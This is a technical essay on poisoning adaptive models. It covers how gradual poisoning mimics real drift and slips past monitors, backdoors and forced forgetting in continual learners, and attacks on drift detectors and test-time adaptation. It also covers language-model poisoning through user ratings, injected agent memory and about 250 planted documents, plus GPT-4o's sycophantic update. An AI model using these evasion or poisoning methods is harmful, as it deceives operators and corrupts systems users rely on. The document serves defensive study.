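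## Whether poisoning can be told from real change

A broker who can't rely on losses to reveal a poisoned baseline might look for poisoning in the data. The baseline's movement is easy to measure, but gradual poisoning and changes in honest trading both cause it.

### The indistinguishability argument

A short argument suggests that no adaptive model can escape this problem by examining its data more closely:

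- An adaptive model has to accept some lasting changes, or it would soon be out of date.
- An attacker who controls enough of the data can produce the same readings as one of those changes.
- A rule that uses only the readings has to treat identical readings identically.
- So a rule that accepts the real change also accepts the attack, and a rule that refuses the attack also refuses the real change.

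Much the same holds if the attacker's imitation is only close. Suppose a rule accepts a real change with probability p and an imitation of it with probability q. Then

|p − q| ≤ d

where d is the total variation distance between the two kinds of data stream, which runs from 0 if they are statistically identical to 1 if they never overlap. If d is 0.1, a rule that accepts the real change 95% of the time accepts the imitation at least 85% of the time.

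The distance covers the whole stream, so it tends to grow as readings accumulate. In a five-minute window with 100 sell orders, the broker's reading varies by chance by about 2.2 percentage points, which easily hides an error of 0.2 points in the imitation. Averaged over 1,500 windows, the chance variation falls below 0.06 points, and the same error is easy to see. But to detect it, the broker would have to know what the real change should look like.

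Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, describe the same difficulty in a fixed set of data. If half the data are real and the other half are spread the same way around a very different average, nothing in the data shows which half is real. An algorithm can still narrow the answer to a short list, in this case two candidates. If more than half the data are real, it can estimate the average to within a limited error, whatever the rest contains.

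An honest majority helps less when the data stream may really be changing. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines gradual drift as a period in which an old and a new pattern coexist while the new one becomes more common. An attacker who supplies a fifth of the readings produces what looks like the start of such a period. Kloft and Laskov's limit on displacement avoids this ambiguity only because they assume that honest data do not drift.

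### Index funds and a group that imitates them

Index funds hold the shares on a published list and sell a company's shares when it leaves the list. Many of them sell on the same day, often near the market close. In the invented surveillance model, this might raise coordinated orders from 5% to 21% of all sell orders for an hour. All 12 readings in that hour would exceed the alert line of 9%, so the model would raise an alert for each and learn nothing from those readings.

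The broker could stop these false alarms with a rule that accepts an hour of high readings before the close. But a group of nominee accounts could then sell together in that hour on any day, and the rule would accept that too. Limiting the rule to days when index changes take effect would leave the group far fewer chances, but the rule would then depend on the index provider's calendar, which isn't part of the readings.

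Giving the model more features would make the imitation more expensive. Index funds usually buy shares in the replacement company as they sell the old one, so if the model recorded both trades, the group would also have to buy shares it might not want. The argument requires only that imitation is possible, but whether it is profitable may matter more to the broker.

If an attack perfectly imitates real change, the data don't affect the odds that it is an attack. Suppose that 99 out of 100 lasting rises in coordinated selling are innocent and the other is an attack that looks just like them. Each rise then has a 1% chance of being an attack, however long the broker studies it. The broker can still decide whether learning from an attack would be worse than ignoring a real change, but can't rule out both mistakes.

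### What a good imitation costs

Imitating real change too closely slows attackers down, so they have a reason to avoid it. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) points out that most drift detectors treat drift as independent of the model in use, whereas an attacker's changes depend on that model. For example, in the fastest attack on the surveillance model, every reading lies exactly on the alert line, 4 points above the running mean. Nothing in honest trading would make readings follow that line, so the broker could check for this pattern.

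To remove this clue, the attacker has to copy the normal variation in the readings. Suppose honest readings are spread evenly from 2% to 8%. If the attacker's readings have the same six-point spread and stay below the alert line, their centre can be at most one point above the running mean. Each window then raises the mean by 1/500 of a point instead of 4/500. Even with full control of the readings, the attacker needs 6,000 windows, or 77 trading days instead of 19, to get the 21% sale accepted. But the readings now match those of a real rise in coordinated selling at the same speed.

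*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) proposes a neural drift detector that reduces the influence of poisoned items on its own training. A detector like this can help when the poison looks different from the data a real change would produce, but not when an attacker has made the poison match that data closely enough.

### A theorem about continual learning

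Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, prove a related limit for models that learn one task after another. At each task, their model chooses new weights that minimise

error on the new task + penalty for moving away from the old weights

The defender sets the strength of the penalty, which is called regularisation. The attacker knows the model's current state and can alter a task's data before the model learns from it. A defence succeeds if the model converges, meaning its error falls towards the lowest achievable level as the number of tasks grows.

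Hu and Duan classify attacks by frequency, size and shift. A frequent attack poisons a fixed share of the tasks, while an infrequent one poisons a fixed number however long training lasts. An attack is unbounded if the average squared size of its alterations to a task can grow at least as fast as the number of tasks, and bounded if it grows more slowly. A shifted attack pushes the data in some direction on average, while a non-shifted one adds noise that averages to zero.

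| Frequency | Size | Shift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded or unbounded | Shifted | No guarantee of convergence |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Non-shifted | No guarantee of convergence |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Convergence with a suitable defence |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Convergence with a suitable defence |

They supply the defences for the last two rows. For the other rows, they prove that on some problems, no regularisation-based method can guarantee convergence.

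The proof uses a model that estimates a single number. Each task provides one noisy measurement, and the update is a weighted average:

new estimate = c × old estimate + (1 − c) × measurement

Stronger regularisation means a c closer to 1. With c = 1 − 1/n, this is the running average with a fixed memory. If the attacker adds Δ to every measurement, the average error after T tasks is

Δ + C(e₀ − Δ)

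where e₀ is the error at the start and C is the product of the T values of c. If C shrinks to zero, the model forgets its initial error but ends up wrong by Δ. If C doesn't shrink to zero, the model keeps part of its initial error even when nobody attacks.

Suppose the right answer is 10, the model starts at 0, and c is 0.9. After 50 tasks without tampering, the average estimate is 9.95. If the attacker adds 2 to each measurement, the average estimate is 11.94.

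An attacker can also prevent convergence with noise that has no shift, by making its variance grow in proportion to the number of tasks, T. Averaging T measurements divides the variance of independent noise by at most T, so more tasks bring no improvement. A noise variance of 100 over 100 tasks leaves a variance of at least 1 in the estimate, and so does a variance of 10,000 over 10,000 tasks.

The calculation treats c as fixed in advance, but a method that chose c after looking at the data would do no better against the shifted attack, because a stream in which every measurement is too high by Δ is identical to an unpoisoned stream whose right answer is Δ higher. The method fails even though the example contains no real change.

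However, the theorem doesn't rule out defending some continual-learning systems. Hu and Duan state it for attackers who poison a constant fraction of tasks, but in their example the attacker poisons all of them. If the attacker poisoned one task in five, the other four would still point to the right answer, and a system that stored every measurement could use the median to limit the damage. Their model keeps no old data, and they leave systems that store and reuse old examples to future work.

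We can also infer little about the amount of harm from a missing guarantee. In the shifted example the lasting error is Δ, which may be small. For the broker, a shift matters only if it is big enough to let the planned sale pass.

### Slow changes that cause no alert

A monitor that can't identify the cause of a change might still warn that something has changed. An adaptive baseline makes this harder because it moves with the data. When a reading rises steadily, a running mean with a memory of n windows lags behind it by n times the rise per window. The broker's model has a memory of 500 windows and raises an alert when the gap exceeds 4 points, so a steady rise causes an alert only if it is faster than 4/500, or 0.008 points per window. A slower rise never causes an alert, no matter how far it goes. With a baseline fixed at 5%, the alert would come as soon as the reading passed 9%.

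*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) tested monitors with fixed baselines on four simulated robots. A trained network controlled each robot, and a second network predicted the robot's next sensor readings. The monitors used the prediction errors from the first 300 steps of each run as their baseline and raised an alert when later errors were unusual by comparison. Hong added a growing error to the velocity readings for the remaining 700 steps. One type of monitor tracked the average of the prediction errors, another tracked their variance, and a third compared individual errors with the highest ones in the baseline.

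All of them had a sharp threshold. The detection rate went from about 0% to about 100% over a narrow range of drift speeds.

| Robot | Prediction error without drift | Threshold, in drift per step | Fell before an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.163 | 0.0003–0.004 | No |
| Hopper | 0.002 | 0.007–0.012 | Yes |
| Walker2d | 0.095 | 0.0003–0.003 | Sometimes |
| Ant | 0.025 | 0.0001–0.001 | No |

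Better prediction didn't lower the threshold. Hopper had the smallest prediction error and the highest threshold, and making the prediction network larger or smaller hardly changed the result. The threshold probably depends on the length of the run. A drift of 0.001 per step adds up to 0.7 over 700 steps, and in a longer run it would keep growing until a monitor with a fixed baseline detected it.

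Hopper, a one-legged robot, often fell before any monitor reacted. At a drift of 0.05 per step, it fell after 25 steps on average, while the monitors needed about 50 steps of data. Hopper was already fragile and fell in about half of the runs even with almost no drift. Still, a warning that depends on accumulated evidence can come too late, as it would for the broker if the manipulation took less time than the monitor needed.

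Hong claims that no monitor detected a false signal that rose and fell in a regular wave, at any strength. The wave's smaller size may be part of the reason, since at the same nominal strength the steady drift ended up 700 times as large as the wave's peak. But size can't fully explain the result, because the most sensitive settings detected a steady drift in HalfCheetah that reached only about 0.21, while none of the monitors tested on the wave detected one with peaks of 0.5.

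Hong's argument that the wave's ups and downs cancel out is hard to accept, because the monitors used squared prediction errors, which can't cancel. The reported detection rate of nearly zero also fits poorly with Walker2d's false-alarm rate of 12% to 44% in runs with almost no drift. The wave result needs independent confirmation. All the drift in these experiments was synthetic, and the monitors did not learn from it, so the experiments measure how well a monitor detects change rather than how easily an attacker can poison it.

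### Changes that repeat

The evidence is firmer that some monitors miss repeating changes. Many drift detectors compare the latest window of data with an earlier one. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) prove in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* that if both windows slide forward and have the same length, the detector misses any pattern that repeats exactly once per window. For example, if each window covers one trading day and the same coordinated sale happens at three o'clock every day, both windows contain one sale and the detector finds no difference.

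Tests on artificial data with windows of 100 readings confirmed this. A detector with two sliding windows missed the repeating pattern, as did one that compared each new window with a fixed reference of the first 100 readings. A fixed reference of 150 readings revealed it. Using several detectors with different windows therefore helps, because an attacker has to find a pattern that all of them miss.

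The same blind spot can be useful. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, where demand changes between weekdays and weekends. A detector with one-day windows flagged the weekends, but one with one-week windows did not and mainly flagged the leak.

An attacker would still have to start the pattern without being noticed, since the first day with a sale differs from the day before. Starting with very small sales might work, but the attack would take longer.

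### Attacks on malware drift detectors

Security companies use drift detectors to find new kinds of malware that their classifiers may misjudge. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the classifier had to label an attacker's file harmless, and the drift detector had to leave it out of the 500 most unusual files, which an analyst would inspect. The attacker knew only a tenth of the original training files and prepared the attack on substitute models.

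One of the drift detectors, CADE, uses an autoencoder to turn each file into a point, then measures its distance from the centre of the harmless files and from the centre of the malware. With Windows files, larger alterations raised the attack's success rate against the classifier alone from about 78% to at least 95%. When the files also had to pass CADE, alterations beyond a certain size made the attack less successful, because they pushed the classifier towards "harmless" but produced files unlike any in the training data.

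Yang and colleagues also planted a backdoor by adding a trigger to harmless, correctly labeled files. The system retrained on the files its drift detector ranked as most unusual, so the detector meant to catch suspicious files also selected the poisoned ones for training. Later malware carrying the same trigger had to look ordinary.

Adding more poisoned files sometimes made this attack less effective. The autoencoder has to rebuild each poisoned file accurately, so it must keep their points apart, and space near the centre of the harmless files is limited. In one test with a small autoencoder, increasing the poisoned files from 100 to 1,000 doubled the average distance between the attacker's malware and that centre. With a larger autoencoder and the same data, the distance didn't grow. The researchers also assumed that every file added during retraining was poisoned, while a real system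 would add unpoisoned files too.

Attackers may therefore struggle to match real data and still get what they want. Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, found a similar conflict when attacking a classifier that did not keep learning. They altered numerical descriptions of Windows malware and checked whether the classifier's scores shifted as a group. Very small alterations barely moved the scores, but only 3.1% of the malware evaded detection. The classifier may have missed much of that even without the alterations, since its accuracy was just over 95%.

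With the largest alterations in the same series of tests, 72% of the altered malware passed, but the population stability index, a common measure of drift, reached 0.51. Analysts usually treat anything above 0.25 as a large shift. Adding a penalty for dissimilarity lowered the index to 0.38 and the success rate to 53%. The index values compare altered malware with the same malware before alteration. A real attacker who supplied only a small part of the stream would cause a much weaker shift, so the attack might go unnoticed.

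A drift detector's alert doesn't show what caused it. In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) poisoned models that learned from the network traffic of smart-home devices. For a simple decision tree, a drift detector raised 13 alerts without poisoning. When the attacker changed every training label, the tree's accuracy fell from 94% to 6%, but the detector raised only 10 alerts. Perhaps the poisoning caused few alerts because it was constant and the detector responds to changes in the pattern of errors. For another model, adding noise to 40% of the training data raised the number of alerts from zero to 24.

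### Information from outside the stream

The indistinguishability argument applies only to rules that rely only on the stream. The index funds and the nominee accounts can produce identical readings, but the funds have registered managers and publish their holdings. A broker who knows who placed the orders can tell the two apart. This works only if identity is hard to fake, but people use nominee accounts to hide who controls them.

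A small set of trusted data can also be enough to tell poisoning from real change. Charikar and colleagues show that if an algorithm has narrowed the possible answers to a list, the number of verified points needed to choose among them grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Suppose the broker needs to know whether honest readings now centre on 5% or 17%, and the readings have a standard deviation of 2.2 points. One reading that the broker has traced to honest accounts would almost always be enough. To choose between 5% and 7% with a 1% risk of error, the broker would need about 27 such readings.

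The trusted readings have to be recent, however. Last year's sample shows what was normal last year, so data from a real change can differ from it as much as data from an attack. Someone has to keep checking new data for as long as the model keeps learning.

Later outcomes also provide evidence. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* notes that detecting a change in what a model's inputs mean usually requires labels, unlike detecting a change in the inputs themselves. The broker's readings can show that coordinated selling has increased, but the broker needs confirmed cases to learn whether such selling is now more or less likely to be part of a manipulation. An investigation may take months to confirm a case, while an attacker with full control of the readings needs only 19 trading days.

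## Repeated exposure in continual learners and language models

The broker's surveillance model only has to learn what normal trading looks like now. Other networks have to learn a series of different things. A home robot may learn one room after another, and an image classifier may have to recognise new kinds of object every month. Poisoning such a network can corrupt what it learned long ago, and can also stop it from learning new things.

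### Why networks forget

A network keeps everything it has learned in the same weights, so training on new data can undo earlier training, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a neuron has one weight, which should be 1 for the first task and 3 for the second. Training on the second task alone moves the weight to 3, and the neuron then gets the first task wrong.

One remedy is a penalty on weight changes, as in Hu and Duan's model. While learning the second task, the neuron then minimises

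(w − 3)² + λ(w − 1)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is 1, the weight settles at 2. A single weight can only compromise between the tasks, but a large network can leave the weights that matter most for old tasks alone and change the others. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a widely used method, estimates each weight's importance from how steeply the old task's error changes with it, and penalises changes to important weights more heavily.

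Another remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples from old tasks into the new training data. If the operator can't keep old data, a second network can generate imitations of it. Some other methods freeze the old parts of the network and add new ones. All of these methods have to preserve old learning while keeping the network able to learn new things.

None of them checks whether the information it preserves is true. *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners* (Umer, Dawson and Polikar, 2020) points out that protection against forgetting also protects any false information an attacker has taught the network.

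### Planting a false memory

Umer and colleagues tested EWC on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network learned five tasks, each using the same digits with the pixels shuffled differently. The attacker stamped a small grey square on 1% of the training images in the later tasks and labelled them "0". The first task's training data stayed clean.

Without an attack, the network's accuracy on the first task was 97.8%. After the attacker poisoned all four later tasks and put the square on half of the first task's test images, accuracy fell to 68.6%. With no squares on the test images, it was still 98%. The network could still classify the original digits, although the paper calls the drop forgetting. It had learned a backdoor, which also worked on a task the attacker had never poisoned.

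Poisoning more tasks made the backdoor stronger. When the attacker poisoned only the last task, average accuracy fell to 91.4%. The averages imply that the network got about 85% of the marked images right after one poisoned task, but only about 39% after four.

Repeating the poisoning didn't strengthen the attack when the false label kept changing. In another test, each task had its own pair of digits, so the square appeared with a different false label each time. When half the test images contained the square, poisoning only the last task reduced accuracy to 75.1%, while poisoning all four reduced it to 76.1%. The researchers think the conflicting labels weakened the association.

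In *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger*, Umer and Polikar (2022) made the attack harder to notice. On the digits, they replaced the square with a faint frame that raised the brightness of the edge pixels from 0 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. They again targeted the first task, this time by poisoning 1% of the training data for the last of five tasks, or about 0.2% of all the training data if the tasks are the same size.

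| Dataset | Protection against forgetting | First-task accuracy without attack | With marked test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, rotated differently in each task | Penalties | 87–88% | 10–14% |
| Digits, rotated differently in each task | Generated replay | 95–97% | 11% |
| Digits, two per task | Generated replay | 96–98% | 45–46% |
| House numbers (SVHN), two digits per task | Generated replay | 55–63% | 14–15% |
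| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), two classes per task | Generated replay | 80–81% | 34–40% |

An accuracy of 45% means that the attack worked almost perfectly, not that the network was guessing between the two digits. The attacker marked only one of the digits, so a network that got every marked image wrong and every unmarked one right would score just under half. On the house numbers and photographs, the network assigned the attacker's label to 98% to 100% of the marked images. Accuracy on the other four tasks fell by no more than four percentage points.

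Poisoning one task did much more damage here than in the 2020 test with shuffled pixels. This may be because rotated digits resemble one another, so an association learned in one task carries over more easily to the next. Umer and Polikar also mixed marked images from the first task into the last task's data when they attacked the replay methods.

Both papers assume an attacker who can choose labels and later put the mark on the images to be misclassified.

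### Erasing earlier learning

An attacker can also cause real forgetting, which affects unmarked inputs too. *BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023), an early attack of this kind, altered the newest task's images so that learning them damaged what the network had learned before. The attacker had the new task's data and a copy of the network, but none of the old data.

The attack therefore first reconstructs the old data by adjusting artificial images until the network confidently assigns them to the old classes. It then adds noise to the new images, chosen so that a training step on them raises the network's error on the reconstructions. This is the two-level problem from the industrial attacks, with a single training step standing in for the full training process. Reconstructed images worked about as well as real ones.

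Abbasi and colleagues measured forgetting by backward transfer, the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks from when the network learned each one to the end of training. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60% on every earlier task, backward transfer is −20. The table shows results for five penalty methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures that the researchers divided into ten tasks. The attacker added noise to every image in the last task, which made up 10% of all the data. The noise could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

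| Method | No noise | Random noise | Attack that ignores the new task | Attack that tries to preserve the new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | −5.2 | −12.2 | −29.1 | −24.7 |
| AFEC | −2.9 | −14.4 | −24.6 | −24.2 |
| ANCL | −0.1 | −3.6 | −30.4 | −6.2 |
| MAS | −1.8 | −9.6 | −17.9 | −22.8 |
| RWALK | −6.0 | −25.5 | −21.6 | −32.5 |

Random noise this strong causes a lot of forgetting by itself, and with RWALK it did more damage than one version of the attack. The advantage of a carefully planned attack is clearer with weaker noise. At a limit of 0.1, random noise left EWC's backward transfer almost unchanged at −5.1, while the attack lowered it to −12.6.

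The attack also lowers accuracy on the new task, so an operator who tested the network on clean examples of that task would probably notice it. With EWC and the stronger noise, accuracy on the new task fell from 68.3% to 25.5%. A version designed to preserve the new task still reduced it to 42.2%, compared with 57.5% under random noise.

Strengthening the penalty gave little protection and made the network worse at its normal job. Smaller attacks caused less forgetting, but the attack still had an effect when it altered only a tenth of the data in the last of five tasks, or 2% of all the data. The attack also weakened as the network learned more tasks. In a version with 20 tasks, poisoning the tenth caused 17.5 points of forgetting, and poisoning the twentieth caused 14.0. Without an attack, forgetting was at most about two points.

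### Choosing what the network replays

An insider can make a network forget without supplying any data, just by controlling which stored examples it replays. Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani (2026) studied this attack in *Amnesia*. Every replayed example is genuine and correctly labeled, so the attacker's share of the data is zero.

The insider replays more examples from classes with a high recorded error and fewer from the rest, so the network gets less practice on the neglected classes. An auditor checks that the amount of replay doesn't change and that the mix of classes stays close to the mix in the store. With ten equally common classes, one version of the audit would allow the insider to drop one class and replay another twice as often.

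These are the average accuracies for ER-ACE, the most accurate replay method on all four datasets when there was no attack. The insider used the less conspicuous of two versions of the attack.

| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.2% | 34.2% |
| CORe50 | 68.7% | 36.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.2% | 23.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 23.5% | 13.1% |

The size of these drops is hard to explain. The network replayed stored examples in batches of 50. By a rough calculation, if ten classes are equally common, replacing one example in a batch with one from another class uses about 4% of the deviation the audit allows. In the CIFAR-10 test, 95% of the batches reportedly used no more than 1% of that allowance, so the mix of classes must have stayed almost the same, yet accuracy nearly halved.

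The insider also favoured high-error examples within each class, and the audit didn't check for this. But when Sharshar and colleagues prioritised such examples without the step that controls the class mix, accuracy rose to 68.6%. The result needs independent confirmation.

### Blocking what comes next

These attacks damage something the network has already learned. Kluss and Bunzel (2026), in *Catastrophic Learning*, instead tried to stop a network from learning a class it hadn't been trained on yet. Their networks learned ten classes one at a time. In the simplest attack, the attacker labels all the handwritten 2s as 9s. When training reaches the real 9s, the network has already learned to associate that label with the shape of a 2.

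This reduced accuracy on the later class by up to 62 percentage points on MNIST and up to 40 on CIFAR-10. In another attack, the attacker kept the labels but replaced the pictures, so the network trained on 9s labeled "2". On MNIST, accuracy fell most, by 60 points, when the attacker poisoned the first class and targeted the last. In both attacks, the attacker altered all the data for one class, about a tenth of the total.

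Kluss and Bunzel also added faint noise to just under half of the 5,000 images in a CIFAR-10 class. When the noise was in the class the network was about to learn, accuracy on clean images of that class usually fell to nearly zero. One of the methods had scored above 80% without the attack. When the noise was in the preceding class, the results were mixed, and accuracy on the later class sometimes rose.

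The most reliable way to block a future class was also the easiest to notice, since anyone who looked at a few training images would see 2s labeled "9". The attacker must also know in advance which class will be added.

### Models that adjust themselves to unlabelled inputs

All these attacks on continual learners rely on labelled training data. Test-time adaptation instead updates a trained model from the unlabelled inputs it receives in use, for example when fog or a new camera makes pictures look different from those in training. Some methods update the averages a network uses to rescale its internal signals. Others adjust the weights to make the model's predictions more confident.

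Because a model usually adapts to a batch of inputs at once, one user's inputs can change another user's result. Suppose a classifier subtracts the batch average from each input and answers "cat" if the result is positive. Normal inputs average 0, so the classifier answers "cat" for an input of 0.5. If an attacker supplies a fifth of the batch and sets each of those inputs to 5, the average rises to 1. The input of 0.5 then becomes −0.5, so the classifier no longer answers "cat".

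An attacker who needs to affect only one batch can do damage much faster than one who has to shift a running average with a long memory. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) describes two earlier single-batch attacks in which a few malicious inputs greatly reduced accuracy. In one of them, the attacker prepared the inputs on a substitute model, and those inputs also worked on models using other adaptation methods.

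Earlier targeted attacks made the model misclassify a whole class, so the attacker's chosen answer suddenly became much more common. An operator can notice that without knowing the right answers. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, designed an attack that targets only inputs carrying a chosen mark and leaves the model's other predictions close to normal.

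The attacker has a copy of the original model but doesn't know how it adapts or what other users will send. To prepare, the attacker repeatedly divides a private set of images into three groups. One group carries the mark and stands in for the victims' inputs, another carries the noise that the attacker will later submit, and the third stays clean. The attacker then adjusts the noise so that marked images get the chosen answer while predictions for the clean images change as little as possible. These two aims conflicted in 99.9% of the steps, so the method prioritizes getting the chosen answer.

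Nguyen and Nguyen tested the attack on three standard sets of artificially degraded pictures and report that it succeeded on around 90% of marked images. The attack works only if the attacker's inputs and the victim's are in the same batch. Unlike in an ordinary backdoor attack, the attacker never alters the original training data, because the model learns from the inputs it is classifying.

### Retraining on records of use

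Other systems collect data while they work and retrain on it later. Some robots plan their movements with a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each possible action. The developer trains this network on a large dataset, then periodically updates it with records from the robot's surroundings.

In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) altered a limited fraction of those records, changing the recorded outcome but not the robot's position or action. They first searched for a world model that was close to the true one but would lead to bad plans. They then chose false outcomes that would move the robot's model towards it during retraining. They also kept the prediction errors caused by the false outcomes close to the model's ordinary errors, much as a gradual attack on a detector stays inside the acceptance region.

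Hu and colleagues report large drops in performance on simulated control tasks, and the poisoned records got past the filters they tested. But in their main experiments, the attacker knew the model's weights, and the filters were not designed to adapt to this attack.

### How users can influence a language model

A language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Its weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so a user who repeats a false claim a thousand times in one conversation doesn't change the answers other people get. Users can still influence later answers in three ways:

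- The operator retrains the model on their feedback.
- The model reads back stored notes from earlier conversations, without any change to its weights.
- A developer trains a later model on text that they have published.

The best-known early case, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, may not involve any of these. Microsoft released Tay, which had the persona of a teenager, on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within about 16 hours, after it had posted racist and other abusive messages.

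Microsoft's chatbot Tay is weak evidence that users poisoned a model, although people often cite it as one that users taught to be racist. Many of its worst posts came from a feature that repeated whatever a user typed after "repeat after me", which requires no learning. Tay may also have learned something from users, since it gave some offensive replies without that command and Microsoft had advertised that it would get smarter as people talked to it. Peter Lee of Microsoft apologised two days after the launch and blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability, but didn't explain what the vulnerability was. Tay does show that people will quickly exploit a system that reuses what they say.

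### Poisoning through feedback

Many chatbots let users rate answers with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the operator can train the model to make highly rated answers more likely. These ratings can noticeably change a model's behaviour even without an attacker. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said the update had added a training signal based on user ratings, and that the changes had weakened the signal keeping such behaviour in check.

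In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) showed how an attacker could deliberately use ratings to change a model's behavior. The attacker asks the model to pick at random between a false statement and a harmless one, then rates the answer up if it is the false statement and down if it is the harmless one. Training on these ratings made the model more likely to produce the false statement in other conversations, where nobody had asked it to choose. The researchers used this method to add invented facts, insecure programming habits and fake financial news to the model.

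The attacker doesn't have to write any training examples, because the model produces the text and the attacker only rates it. But the researchers did the retraining themselves, whereas a company might combine ratings from many users or discard suspicious ones. The experiments therefore don't show how many ratings it would take to influence a commercial chatbot.

The attacker's share of all ratings may also understate the risk. If the false statement is about something the attacker has invented, no honest user will ask about it, so nearly all the ratings on that topic will come from the attacker.

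### Poisoning stored memory

Some language-model agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as databases and web browsers, store records of past requests. When a new request arrives, the agent looks up similar records and uses them as examples. A false record can therefore change what the agent does without any retraining.

In *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) poisoned such a memory by sending ordinary requests. In one case, the attacker wanted questions about one patient to retrieve another patient's data. The attacker's early requests included extra text that led the agent to record a false reason for switching patients. The attacker then repeated the request with less and less of this text, until the agent stored the false reasoning alongside a request that looked normal.

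On average, the agents stored the false records in more than 95% of attempts, and later requests from victims went wrong more than 70% of the time. The attack requires a memory that several users share. Each step prepares for the next, as in gradual poisoning, but the effect ends when the agent stops retrieving the false records. Poison that has changed a model's weights remains even after the operator deletes the data.

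Companies have already tried to influence the private memories of people's assistants. In *Manipulating AI memory for profit* (2026), Microsoft's security researchers reported finding more than 50 prompts from 31 companies written for this purpose. Some were in links behind buttons offering to summarise a web page with AI. When a user clicked one, the link also passed the assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The prompts don't show how often an assistant stored the instruction or changed its recommendations because of it.

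### When a count matters more than a share

In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that the size of a language model's training data, which may contain billions of documents, gives less protection than it appears to against an attacker who publishes text for a later model to learn from. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on data that included a small number of poisoned documents. Each of these began with ordinary text, followed by a marker phrase and then random words. The researchers aimed to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input.

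The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the researchers trained larger ones on proportionally more text. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while 100 didn't work reliably. Those 250 documents made up about 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text but only about 0.00016% of the largest model's.

A very simple network shows how this can happen. Suppose its output is

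w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where x₂ is 1 if the text contains the marker phrase and 0 if it doesn't. On clean text x₂ is 0, so w₂ has no effect on the error and training leaves it unchanged. Only poisoned documents move w₂. If each one closes a tenth of the gap between w₂ and the value the attacker wants, 22 documents close 90% of it, whether the rest of the data contains a thousand clean documents or a billion.

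In a real language model, the marker phrase shares weights with other text, so training on clean text may still interfere with the backdoor. But clean text contains few or no examples of the phrase followed by something sensible, so it does little to correct the false association.

The experiments don't show whether the pattern continues in much larger models, or for backdoors that do something more complicated than produce gibberish. The attacker also has to get the documents into the training data, which developers filter.

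The result doesn't apply directly to attacks that shift a model's baseline. A backdoor changes the response to a phrase that almost nobody else uses, whereas the group behind the coordinated share sales wants to change what the surveillance model treats as normal. Honest trading also affects that baseline, and as long as the model keeps learning from it, the group's proportion of the training data limits how far the baseline can move.

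In the invented surveillance model, an attacker who sets 250 readings in a row at the alert line raises the mean from 5% to 7%. If the attacker spreads the same 250 readings evenly over 25,000 windows, a share of 1%, the mean levels off only about 0.04 percentage points above 5%, because the unpoisoned readings in between undo almost all of the effect.

An autoencoder might be closer to the language-model case. If the planned sale combined price, volume and account activity in a way that honest trading never does, honest data might do little to correct what the network had learned from it. The number of poisoned examples could then matter more than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues tested only language models, so confirming this would require a separate experiment.

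## Defences that choose what the model learns from

Poisoned data can't change a model until the model learns from them. An operator can therefore try to keep them out of the update or reduce their influence on it.

### Refusing to learn from alerts

The surveillance model in the share-sale example already has one such defence, a rule against learning from windows that raise an alert. Without this rule, an attacker with full control could submit windows in which every sell order was coordinated. Each window would pull the mean towards 100%, and the 21% sale would pass after 68 windows, less than one trading day. With the rule, the fastest attack takes 1,500 windows. The rule also stops the attacker with a 20% share, who could otherwise raise the mean to about 24%.

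Excluding flagged inputs from training works less well against gradual poisoning, which moves the baseline in steps that raise no alert. Rubinstein and colleagues measured this on a network monitor that used principal component analysis (PCA). The monitor retrained from scratch every week and left out any traffic it had flagged. In a simulation, an attacker added junk traffic along the route of a planned attack, raising the average traffic there by a fixed percentage each week.

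When the junk traffic grew by 5% a week, the monitor rejected only about 5% of it. After three weeks the monitor missed half of the attacks, compared with 3.67% before the poisoning. When the junk traffic grew by 15% a week, the monitor rejected much more at first but still missed over 70% of attacks after three weeks. Within about a month, its rejection rate had fallen to the same level as under the slower poisoning.

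Kravchik and colleagues saw the same weakness in their autoencoder. With artificial signals and unlimited time, they could make it accept any target within its output limits.

The rule also prevents the model from learning real changes that happen suddenly. If honest coordinated selling jumped from 5% to 10% overnight, every window would raise an alert and the mean would not move until someone reset it.

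### Replacing the mean with a median

Robust statistics are methods whose results change little when a small part of the data is wrong. Suppose the broker has nine honest readings, in per cent: 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7. Their mean and their median, the middle value, are both 5. If an attacker adds two readings of 21, the mean rises to 7.9 but the median stays at 5, as it would even if the two readings were 100.

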